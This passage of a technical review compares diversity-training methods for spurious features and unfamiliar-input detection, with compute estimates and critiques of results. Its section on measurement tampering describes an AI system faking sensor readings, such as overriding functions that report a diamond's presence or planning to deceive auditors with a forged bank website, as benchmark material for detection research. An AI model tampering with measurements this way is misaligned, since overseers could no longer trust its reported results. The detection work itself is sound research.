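The improvement came from averaging. Under oracle selection, the best of five SED models scored 38.3% on ImageNet-A and the best of 50 scored 39.0%, compared with 37.9% for the single model, so there is little sign that any one model had learned an ignored feature that works much better on these photographs. This fits Lin and colleagues' argument that averaging helps when models rely on different spurious features.

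The disagreement penalty may not be the main cause either. To save time, SED uses only a random pair of models for each batch. When Rubinstein and colleagues used all five models for every batch, accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 42.4% to 37.6%, below that of the ordinary ensemble. They also noticed that random selection sometimes made the models more diverse even without the disagreement penalty.

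How SED picks hard photographs seems to matter little for accuracy. Rubinstein and colleagues made a fixed list of about 18,000 training photographs on which the pretrained network's confidence was below 0.2, and trained the models to disagree only on those. Average accuracy was within half a point of SED's on every test set. With a ResNet-18 in place of the transformer, SED was no more accurate than an ordinary ensemble.

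Results on Waterbirds are more relevant to ignored features. The models were trained on the ordinary version of the dataset, not the completely correlated one. The average of four models had a worst-group accuracy of 80.6% with SED, 78.3% with either D-BAT or DivDis, and 72.0% with ordinary training. The best single model from each method reached 87.2% with DivDis, 83.5% with SED, 78.3% with D-BAT, and 76.5% with ordinary training. D-BAT and DivDis used the validation images as their unlabelled set, while SED used only the training images. SED therefore recovered much of the benefit without extra images when the training data included exceptions to the correlation.

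SED's second purpose is to detect unfamiliar images. Its score takes the highest probability that any model gives each label and averages these values over the labels. If every model puts all its probability on one label, the score is proportional to the number of different labels predicted. With this score, an SED ensemble distinguished ImageNet photographs from a collection with other kinds of object with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.923 for the best ordinary ensemble. The D-BAT and DivDis ensembles reached 0.939 with the same score. The SED ensemble that was best at detecting slightly corrupted photographs classified only 1% of normal ImageNet photographs correctly, so a user would need a separate classifier.

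### Disagreeing on blurred images

*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* is the 2026 remote-sensing study in which heads disagree on blurred satellite images. Its only aim is to detect unfamiliar inputs. It uses spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. This can save energy on special hardware of the kind a satellite might carry.

The researchers chose blur by testing how different image changes affected five separately trained networks. They measured the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is zero for complete certainty and rises as the probabilities spread out. Entropy was 0.08 on unaltered images, 0.10 after a quarter turn, 0.65 with added noise and 0.75 with strong blur. Blur also preserves a scene's main areas of colour and rough layout, whereas noise can severely distort an image's statistics.

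Training blurs 30% of the images in each batch. The heads learn the correct labels of the unblurred images and are rewarded for moving away from their average prediction on the blurred ones. Three networks with five heads each achieved an AUC of 0.971 for telling the training collection from another set of aerial images. Five complete networks achieved 0.948, and the same three networks with heads trained without the reward achieved 0.951. With the reward, the three networks were 98.3% accurate on familiar images, compared with 98.4% for the five complete networks. On a second type of spiking network, the advantage over five complete networks was only 0.3 points.

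These results do not show whether blur could help recover an ignored feature. A blurred photograph of a cow on grass still shows both the animal and the grass, and both still indicate the same label. Two heads can disagree on the label only if at least one is wrong, and the reward does not favour the head that uses the animal.

### Counting pairs

Methods that do not use a separate unlabelled set need no extra images, but they still take more computation than training one ordinary network. Most diversity penalties compare every pair of models, and *M* models form *M*(*M* − 1)/2 pairs. Five models form 10 pairs, 64 form 2,016 and 96 form 4,560.

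How much a pair costs depends on the penalty. For the dot product of input gradients that Teney and colleagues used in 2021, it can cost almost nothing, because the sum over pairs has a shortcut:

Σ ∇*gᵢ* · ∇*gⱼ* = ½ (|Σ ∇*gᵢ*|² − Σ |∇*gᵢ*|²),

where the sum on the left counts each pair once. With 96 classifiers, 97 squared lengths replace 4,560 dot products. The remaining work grows only in proportion to the number of classifiers, in line with Teney and colleagues' own description of their method's cost.

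The second derivatives add more computation, and made training take about 1.5 times as long for Ross and colleagues. To find gradients, the computer makes a backward pass from the network's output to its input. A penalty on input gradients depends on the result of this pass, so the computer must also differentiate the pass and keep its intermediate results in memory.

Teney and colleagues limited the computation needed by applying the penalty only to small classifiers, all trained on the same batches. They ran every experiment on one laptop with a GeForce GTX 1050 Ti graphics card, which could train 96 classifiers at once.

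Training more classifiers is not always worth even this modest amount of computation. On the photographs of activities in unusual settings (BAR), the best of 64 classifiers was 67.1% accurate and the best of 8 was 66.8%, a difference within the variation between runs. A set of 64 has 72 times as many pairs of classifiers as a set of 8. Larger sets helped more on the four-block images.

### Complete networks and shared heads

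A rough count of compute allows a comparison of the methods when the feature extractor is also trained. If a forward pass of one batch through a complete network takes 1 unit, the backward pass takes about 2 by a common approximation, so an ordinary training step takes about 3 units per network.

Lee and colleagues estimated that a DivDis step takes about twice as much compute as an ordinary one because it uses both a labelled and an unlabelled batch. That comes to about 6 units, regardless of the number of heads. Smaller batches would reduce both time and memory.

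In D-BAT, the first model takes 3 units of compute per training step. Each later model takes 6 because it trains on an unlabelled batch as well as a labelled one, plus 1 for each earlier model, which must run a forward pass on the unlabelled batch. The total for *M* models is therefore 3 + 6(*M* − 1) + *M*(*M* − 1)/2. Storing the earlier models' predictions removes the last term, but this works only if training doesn't alter the unlabelled images at random.

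The table gives the compute needed to train every member for one step. It excludes small heads and the penalty formulas themselves, and it applies the factor of 1.5 to the gradient penalty.

| Method | 2 models | 5 models | 64 models | 96 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ordinary networks | 6 | 15 | 192 | 288 |
| Gradient penalty, complete networks | 9 | 22.5 | 288 | 432 |
| D-BAT, earlier predictions stored | 9 | 27 | 381 | 573 |
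| D-BAT, earlier predictions recomputed | 10 | 37 | 2,397 | 5,133 |
| DivDis, shared extractor | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With two models, the methods' training compute differs by less than a factor of two. The large figures for D-BAT matter little in practice, since Pagliardini and colleagues designed it for small ensembles and used two models in most experiments. D-BAT can take longer to finish because it trains its models one after another, while separate ordinary networks can train simultaneously on different machines. It needs less memory than training all the networks together, because it updates only one at a time.

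Freezing the extractor reduces computation further. In the remote-sensing study, each network has about 12.5 million parameters and each head about 0.1 million. Three networks with five heads each therefore have 39 million parameters together, about 38% fewer than five complete networks. A new image also passes through three large networks instead of five.

This saving has a drawback, because heads on a frozen extractor can use only the information the extractor has kept. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) describe a similar trade-off in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, their survey of methods that estimate how far to trust a prediction. Single networks need the least computation, shared extractors need more, and complete separate networks need the most but give the strongest estimates. They add that some single-network methods are nearly as good at detecting unfamiliar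 inputs, so more computation does not always improve detection.

### Random pairs and generated images

SED combines a frozen network with random pairs. Rubinstein and colleagues measured how much time the pairs save. Each row of the table gives the time for one epoch on ImageNet.

| Ensemble size | Models used for each batch | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 53 seconds |
| 5 | 3 | 388 seconds |
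| 5 | 5 | 585 seconds |
| 50 | 2 | 2,189 seconds |
| 50 | 10 | 7,244 seconds |

Using a random pair of models for each batch, instead of every model, made training an ensemble of five 11 times as fast. The available hardware could not train an ensemble of 50 when every batch used every model. Complete experiments took 2 to 12 hours on graphics cards with 12 gigabytes of memory.

In Rubinstein and colleagues' timings, an epoch of SED training with 50 models took 41 times as long as one with five. They nevertheless describe the compute needed for training as constant, however many models there are, because each batch involves only one pair of models. Batch sizes ranged from 16 to 256 across the experiments, which may explain part of the increase.

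Even if the compute needed for training did not grow with the ensemble, each model would learn from fewer batches. If only the selected pair learns from a batch, each model trains on 40% of the batches in an ensemble of five, but only 4% in an ensemble of 50. This may be one reason the ensemble of 50 was less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

DiffDiv also requires training and running an image generator. The generator has only about 9 million parameters, but making 3,000 images at 250 denoising steps each takes 750,000 steps. Training it for 800 epochs on the 1,634 UTKFace training images means processing about 1.3 million images, counting repeats. Finding the right stage of the generator's training requires generating images at several points and training an ensemble on each set. The 100 classifiers are full ResNet-18 networks, so they probably account for much of the total computation.

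### Repeated runs for tuning

These figures are for a single training run, but each method has at least one penalty weight to set, and the useful values vary greatly. D-BAT's best weights ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 1, so a search in factors of ten would take seven runs. Lee and colleagues tried 16 combinations of weights for DivDis, which takes about as much compute as 32 ordinary runs. In DiffDiv, Scimeca and colleagues searched weights between 0.001 and 10 for each penalty with ensembles of 100 networks. Trying only five values for one penalty on one dataset would mean training 500 networks.

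The first D-BAT model does not depend on the penalty weight, so a user can train it once and retrain only the later models for each weight. If the feature extractor is frozen, the user can also compute its output once and reuse it in every run, as long as training does not randomly alter the images. These savings make it practical to try many settings, but if the features are completely correlated in the training set, the user still needs some examples on which they conflict to see which setting is better.

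## Disagreeing only on selected examples, 2025

D-BAT and DivDis apply their penalties to every unlabelled photograph, so their results depend on a mix rate that users seldom know. In September 2025, Daniels and colleagues proposed ACE (algorithm for concept extrapolation), which trains two heads to disagree only on the photographs where they already differ most and leaves them free to agree on the rest.

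The name ACE was in use before the 2025 paper. Fortune (2023) reported that the start-up Aligned AI had tried a method called ACE on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level during training. Ordinary agents learn to run to the right and ignore the coin. With ACE, an agent learned to go for the coin after 50 examples with the coin in other places. Fortune also reported that a patent for ACE was pending and that investors had valued the company at $24 million. Stuart Armstrong, a co-founder of Aligned AI, co-wrote the 2025 paper, and the company partly funded the work, so it has a financial interest in the results.

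### One batch of ten photographs

With two heads and two labels, there are two ways to disagree. Either head 1 predicts "cow" and head 2 "camel", or the reverse. These are the disagreement groups. The user sets a lower bound on the mix rate, which is the smallest share of unlabelled photographs on which the features should conflict, and divides it between the groups. From a batch of *N* photographs, ACE selects the

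*k* = ⌊*N* · *r*⌋

photographs most likely to belong to each group, where *r* is that group's part of the bound and the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose a batch has ten photographs and the bound is 0.2, or 0.1 for each group. Then *k* is 1. The table shows the probability of "cow" from each head and, for each group, the product of the two relevant probabilities. The algorithm doesn't have the descriptions in the first column.

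| Photograph | Head 1, "cow" | Head 2, "cow" | Group "cow, camel" | Group "camel, cow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cow on grass | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Cow on grass | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Cow on grass | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Camel on sand | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Camel on sand | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Camel on sand | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
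| Cow on sand | 0.40 | 0.10 | **0.36** | 0.06 |
| Cow on sand | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Camel on grass | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.07 | **0.27** |

ACE selects the two photographs whose figures are in bold and treats each group's labels as if a person had assigned them. These are called hard pseudo-labels because they are definite answers instead of probabilities. The loss on a selected photograph is the sum of the two heads' ordinary losses on these labels, which equals the negative logarithm of the product in the table. This loss is 1.02 for the cow on sand and 1.31 for the camel on grass.

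At this stage, both heads tend to classify by the background, and head 1 gives the selected cow on sand a 40% probability of being a cow. Training pushes this probability towards 100% and pushes the 70% probability that head 1 gives the camel on grass of being a cow towards zero. Both changes move head 1 towards classifying by the animal, while head 2's predictions based on the background become more confident. The other eight photographs, including the second cow on sand, have no effect on this part of the loss. As in the earlier methods, both heads also learn from the labelled photographs, and a weight balances the two parts of the loss.

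Hard pseudo-labels penalise uncertain predictions, but the mutual information in DivDis does not. If both heads gave each label a probability of 0.5, ACE's loss on each selected photograph would be 1.39. Selecting from each group separately also penalises a pair of heads if one of them predicts "cow" in every conflict, because the group "camel, cow" would then have no good candidates.

The bound starts at zero and rises linearly with each epoch. Early in training, the two heads have hardly separated, so their differences don't reliably show which photographs contain real conflicts. Selecting only a few photographs at that stage probably avoids many mistakes. When Daniels and colleagues removed the schedule, results with a final bound of 0.5 became much worse at low mix rates, while results with a bound of 0.1 changed little.

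The number of disagreement groups grows quickly with the number of heads. With two labels, *F* heads can give 2^*F* combinations of answers. All the heads agree in two of these, leaving 2^*F* − 2 disagreement groups, or 6 for three heads, 30 for five and 1,022 for ten. All the experiments used two heads, and the main ones used batches of 64 unlabelled examples. With five heads and the same batch size, splitting a bound of 0.1 equally among the 30 groups would give each about 0.2 of an example, which rounds down to none.

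### Which mix rates suit each loss

Daniels and colleagues justify the design with an argument about proper scoring rules. Here, a loss is proper if no pair of models has a lower loss than the correct pair, in which one model follows the animal and the other the background. The table applies their two-model results to the earlier set of 1,000 photographs, which has 150 cows on sand, 100 camels on grass and a mix rate of 0.25.

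| Penalty | Proper when | Proper for the 1,000 photographs? |
|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | The mix rate is 1 | No |
| DivDis | The two features are statistically independent | No |
| ACE | No group's bound exceeds that group's true share | Yes with a bound of 0.2, no with 0.25 |

For DivDis, independence requires a mix rate of

P(cow) · P(sand) + P(camel) · P(grass),

which is 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.5 for these photographs. The required rate moves when the classes are unbalanced. In the CelebA-CC sets that Daniels and colleagues built, DivDis's penalty is proper at a mix rate of about 0.75 and is nearly so at 1. This may be one reason why Benoit and colleagues found that DivDis depended so little on the mix rate for these faces.

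ACE fails at a bound of 0.25, even though this is the true mix rate, because an equal division requires 125 photographs from each group and there are only 100 camels on grass. The other 25 would have to be photographs that the correct pair labels differently. On unbalanced datasets, Daniels and colleagues therefore apply a single bound to both groups combined. This was necessary for CelebA-CC, where, at a mix rate of 0.5, one kind of conflict makes up 49% of the images and the other 1%. The combined version no longer protects against a head that predicts the same label in every conflict.

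A proper loss need not lead to the correct pair. As Daniels and colleagues point out, ordinary training is also proper, because the correct pair makes no training errors, but two copies of the background classifier make none either. The proofs also consider each diversity penalty without the classification loss. When both are included, D-BAT can still work below a mix rate of 1 if its weight α is small enough for the training labels to outweigh the diversity penalty on cows on grass.

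The proof for ACE treats the whole unlabelled set as one batch, but real batches vary. If each kind of conflict makes up 5% of the set and the bound is exactly right at 0.1, ACE selects three examples per group from a batch of 64. By a binomial calculation, about 37% of these batches contain fewer than three examples of a given kind, so a bound somewhat below the true rate is safer.

Daniels and colleagues argue that maximum disagreement is not the right goal for most unlabelled sets. Marchant and colleagues raised a separate question, which was whether the smooth surrogate losses really maximise disagreement. Marchant and colleagues also describe a 2025 method by Mishra and Liu for estimating errors on new data. It discounts disagreement where the labelled and unlabelled data overlap, which is another way to avoid forcing models to differ on cows on grass.

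### Six datasets at five mix rates

The main experiment compared ACE, D-BAT and DivDis on labelled data in which the two features were completely correlated, with mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 in the unlabelled set. The six datasets were points in a plane, digits with clothing, digits with vehicles, Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and a two-label version of the sentence pairs from MultiNLI. ACE ran with bounds of 0.1 and 0.5. Each setting had three runs. The main measure counted accuracy on both features, so a method needed one accurate head for each feature to score well.

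ACE did better than D-BAT and DivDis when its bound was no higher than the true mix rate and fairly close to it. Daniels and colleagues do not claim this advantage when the bound is too high or far too low. At a mix rate of 0.1, a batch of 64 has about six real conflicts, but a bound of 0.5 eventually makes ACE select 32 examples. At a mix rate of 1, a bound of 0.1 makes ACE use only about a tenth of the conflicts, while D-BAT uses all of them.

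Worst-group accuracy on the birds, faces and sentences fits the theory less well. ACE with a bound of 0.5 did about as well as or better than every other method at all five mix rates, even though the bound was too high for two of them. The gradual schedule may have limited the harm from setting it too high.

Parts of the experimental set-up favoured ACE. In the two-dimensional experiment, Lee and colleagues had spread their points evenly over each quadrant, but Daniels and colleagues used four tight clusters, which suit ACE because it depends on confident predictions. On images, the other methods trained for five epochs, while D-BAT trained two complete networks for half that long each. ACE's results also depended heavily on whether it used separate or combined groups. Separate groups worked better on the balanced datasets and combined groups on the unbalanced ones, so a user needs some idea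 of how common each kind of conflict is.

ACE's clearest practical advantage is in tuning. Daniels and colleagues chose settings by the total loss on held-out labelled and unlabelled data, using no labels from the new distribution. This loss correlated almost perfectly with test accuracy for ACE, while for D-BAT and DivDis the strength of the correlation depended on the mix rate. When ACE's loss was measured on labelled data alone, a lower loss tended to go with worse test results. The user still has to choose between the two heads.

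### Waterbirds with exceptions

Daniels and colleagues also tested the methods on ordinary Waterbirds, which includes exceptions to the correlation. The table gives test accuracy and its variation between runs. One head counts as the bird classifier and the other as the background classifier.

| Method | Birds, average | Birds, worst group | Background, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% ± 2.9 | 51.1% ± 10.2 | 63.1% ± 2.9 |
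| D-BAT | 60.2% ± 19.4 | 33.1% ± 23.4 | 68.7% ± 1.5 |
| DivDis | 91.0% ± 3.2 | 67.7% ± 8.1 | 72.9% ± 1.3 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9% ± 1.3 | 53.9% ± 12.8 | 74.0% ± 3.6 |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8% ± 0.4 | 70.9% ± 2.3 | 90.7% ± 1.1 |

The paper describes ACE's worst-group accuracy as substantially higher than DivDis's, but the difference of 3.2 points is well within DivDis's variation of 8.1. With a bound of 0.1, ACE did worse than DivDis on birds. ACE's large gain was in the background head, where it led by almost 18 points with a bound of 0.5. It separated the two features better without clearly improving the classifier a user would want.

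These scores also rely on oracle test data, and the baselines are weak. In experiments by Rubinstein and colleagues and by Kirichenko and colleagues, even ordinary training exceeded ACE's best worst-group accuracy in the table. Differences in training length and tuning probably explain much of this gap.

In another test, one head learned from bird labels and the other from background labels. D-BAT's average accuracy on birds rose from 60.2% to 89.6%. Daniels and colleagues suggest that its first model learned the background more cleanly, which made contradicting that model a better way to learn the bird. With a bound of 0.5, ACE's worst-group accuracy rose to 75.6% (± 7.0 points).

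A user who already knows that the background is the problem now has a stronger option. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, pasted cut-out objects onto random backgrounds. They averaged a pretrained network's representations of each object over many backgrounds, then trained the network to produce that average on any background. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds exceeded 90% even when bird type and background were perfectly correlated in the labelled data. The training images used birds and scenery from the same collections as Waterbirds, which probably helped. The method needs no unlabelled examples in which the features conflict, but it can't discover unknown spurious features.

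### Estimating the mix rate

With ACE, the user must choose a bound for the unknown mix rate. Daniels and colleagues propose trying many bounds and comparing the losses on held-out data. ACE averages the loss over the selected examples, so the average should stay roughly level until the bound exceeds the true mix rate. Beyond that point, the selection has to include photographs such as cows on grass, which should raise the average. If both heads are 99% sure of "cow", one such photograph has a loss of 4.6, compared with 0.02 for a real conflict on which each head is 99% sure of its assigned label.

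The held-out loss was a very strong signal of the mix rate on the two stacked-image datasets and a moderate one on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC. Using it still requires deciding how much of a rise in the loss is too much. Daniels and colleagues take the highest bound whose loss is within the 20th percentile. They call this threshold ad hoc because they chose it knowing the true mix rates and the test results, and they have not shown that it works on other datasets.

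The paper also describes the threshold as 20% of the range of losses, and the two rules can select different bounds. Suppose that bounds of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 give losses of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.40 and 0.90. The range is 0.80, so the second rule accepts any loss up to 0.26 and selects a bound of 0.3. Only the lowest of the five losses is in the bottom fifth, so the first rule selects 0.1. Either rule requires many training runs, especially because Daniels and colleagues varied the bound for the smaller group as well as the total.

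### Detecting tampered measurements

Daniels and colleagues also tried ACE on language models, using a test from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). In measurement tampering, an AI system interferes with measurements to make a result look good. A detector has to distinguish real successes from fake ones when every measurement is positive in both cases.

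In one dataset, each example is a short Python program about a vault that holds a diamond. A "robber" and a "protector" each take several actions, and then three measurements record how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the printed description mentions a diamond. In a fake success, the robber might remove the diamond and leave an equally hard rock, while other lines of code replace the functions that report the shine and the description. The second dataset consists of stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI told to make a certain profit. In some, the AI plans to deceive the auditors instead, for example with a forged bank website.

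Each dataset has a trusted part, in which the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, in which they sometimes don't. The diamond's presence and positive measurements are therefore completely correlated in the trusted part. ACE used the trusted part as its labelled set and the untrusted part as its unlabelled set. The measurements are almost always positive when the diamond is still there, so Daniels and colleagues used only the disagreement group in which the measurements are positive but the diamond is missing. They set the bound at 0.1, which was close to the true rate, since about 10% of the untrusted examples were fake successes of this kind.

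The score is the AUC for telling real successes from fake ones. Over eight random seeds, ACE beat DivDis on both datasets, by more on the stories, and both methods beat two simple baselines. The best method was "probing for evidence of tamper", an existing method from Roger and colleagues, which scored 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within one point of it on the diamonds.

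The probing method trains a small classifier on a language model's internal values to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose contradictory measurements suggest a failed attempt at tampering. ACE doesn't use the untrusted measurements, so Daniels and colleagues suggest it could be useful against a system that never leaves traces of failed attempts. Their experiment doesn't test this. The benchmark's two other datasets, about properties of texts and the correctness of programs, would have been a natural test because, according to Roger and colleagues, failed tampering leaves no strong evidence in either of them.

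The probing scores were also higher than the 0.95 and 0.86 that Roger and colleagues obtained. Daniels and colleagues suspect that random variation in the underlying language model caused the difference, and they warn against comparing the two sets of results directly.

Oliver Daniels, ACE's first author, had reviewed the benchmark in January 2025. Daniels called some of its tasks especially convoluted, noted that hardly anyone had used it, and doubted that people could construct robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they want AI systems to do. Daniels still considered the benchmark useful for testing methods for supervising AI.

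### Disagreement on irrelevant features

The more serious limit that Daniels and colleagues acknowledge is that models can disagree based on something unrelated to either feature, as Pagliardini and colleagues had warned in D-BAT. Suppose a fifth of the unlabelled photographs have a slight blue tint from the camera, and none of the labelled ones do. Both heads could classify by the background but give opposite answers whenever they detect the tint. With a bound of 0.2, ACE could then select the tinted photographs and reach a low loss without either head learning about the animal.

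This would also undermine the estimate of the mix rate. The held-out loss rises at the true mix rate only if the heads run out of examples on which they can easily disagree, and an irrelevant difference gives them more. A low loss would then make the bound look safe even though the heads had learned the irrelevant difference.

The tampering test carries this risk because the untrusted examples are harder as well as less reliable. The trusted diamond programs use only 29 simple templates for the actions, while the untrusted ones also use 76 harder ones. Heads could therefore disagree on unfamiliar code, whether or not it involves tampering. Daniels and colleagues suggest adding a penalty on differences between the network's internal descriptions of labelled and unlabelled examples, so that the heads can't easily distinguish the two sets, but they have not tested this combination.

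### Several adaptations of one model, 2026

No independent test of ACE comparable to Benoit and colleagues' study of D-BAT and DivDis seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest new method, presented in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), applies the idea after a model is already in use. It builds on methods that adjust a trained network as new, unlabelled images arrive, usually by making its predictions more confident. Teney and Abbasnejad, who worked on the 2021 gradient penalty, are among the paper's authors.

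Confidence is not enough to identify the right adjustment, just as completely correlated labels are not enough to identify the right feature. In five runs of one existing method on blurred ImageNet photographs, the final uncertainty was almost identical, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Shamsi and colleagues therefore adapt several copies of the network's normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through it, using a diversity term to keep the copies different, and average the predictions.

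Of the diversity terms they tried, a penalty on the dot product of the copies' input gradients, as in the 2021 method, worked best. The printed formula has a minus sign that would reward similar gradients, but this is presumably a mistake, since the text describes a penalty. Accuracy improved by 3 to 4 points on mixtures of image corruptions and by 2 to 3 points when images arrived one at a time. Most of the improvement on single images seems to come from averaging, since averaging several copies of a vision transformer without any diversity term already improved accuracy by 2.23 points.
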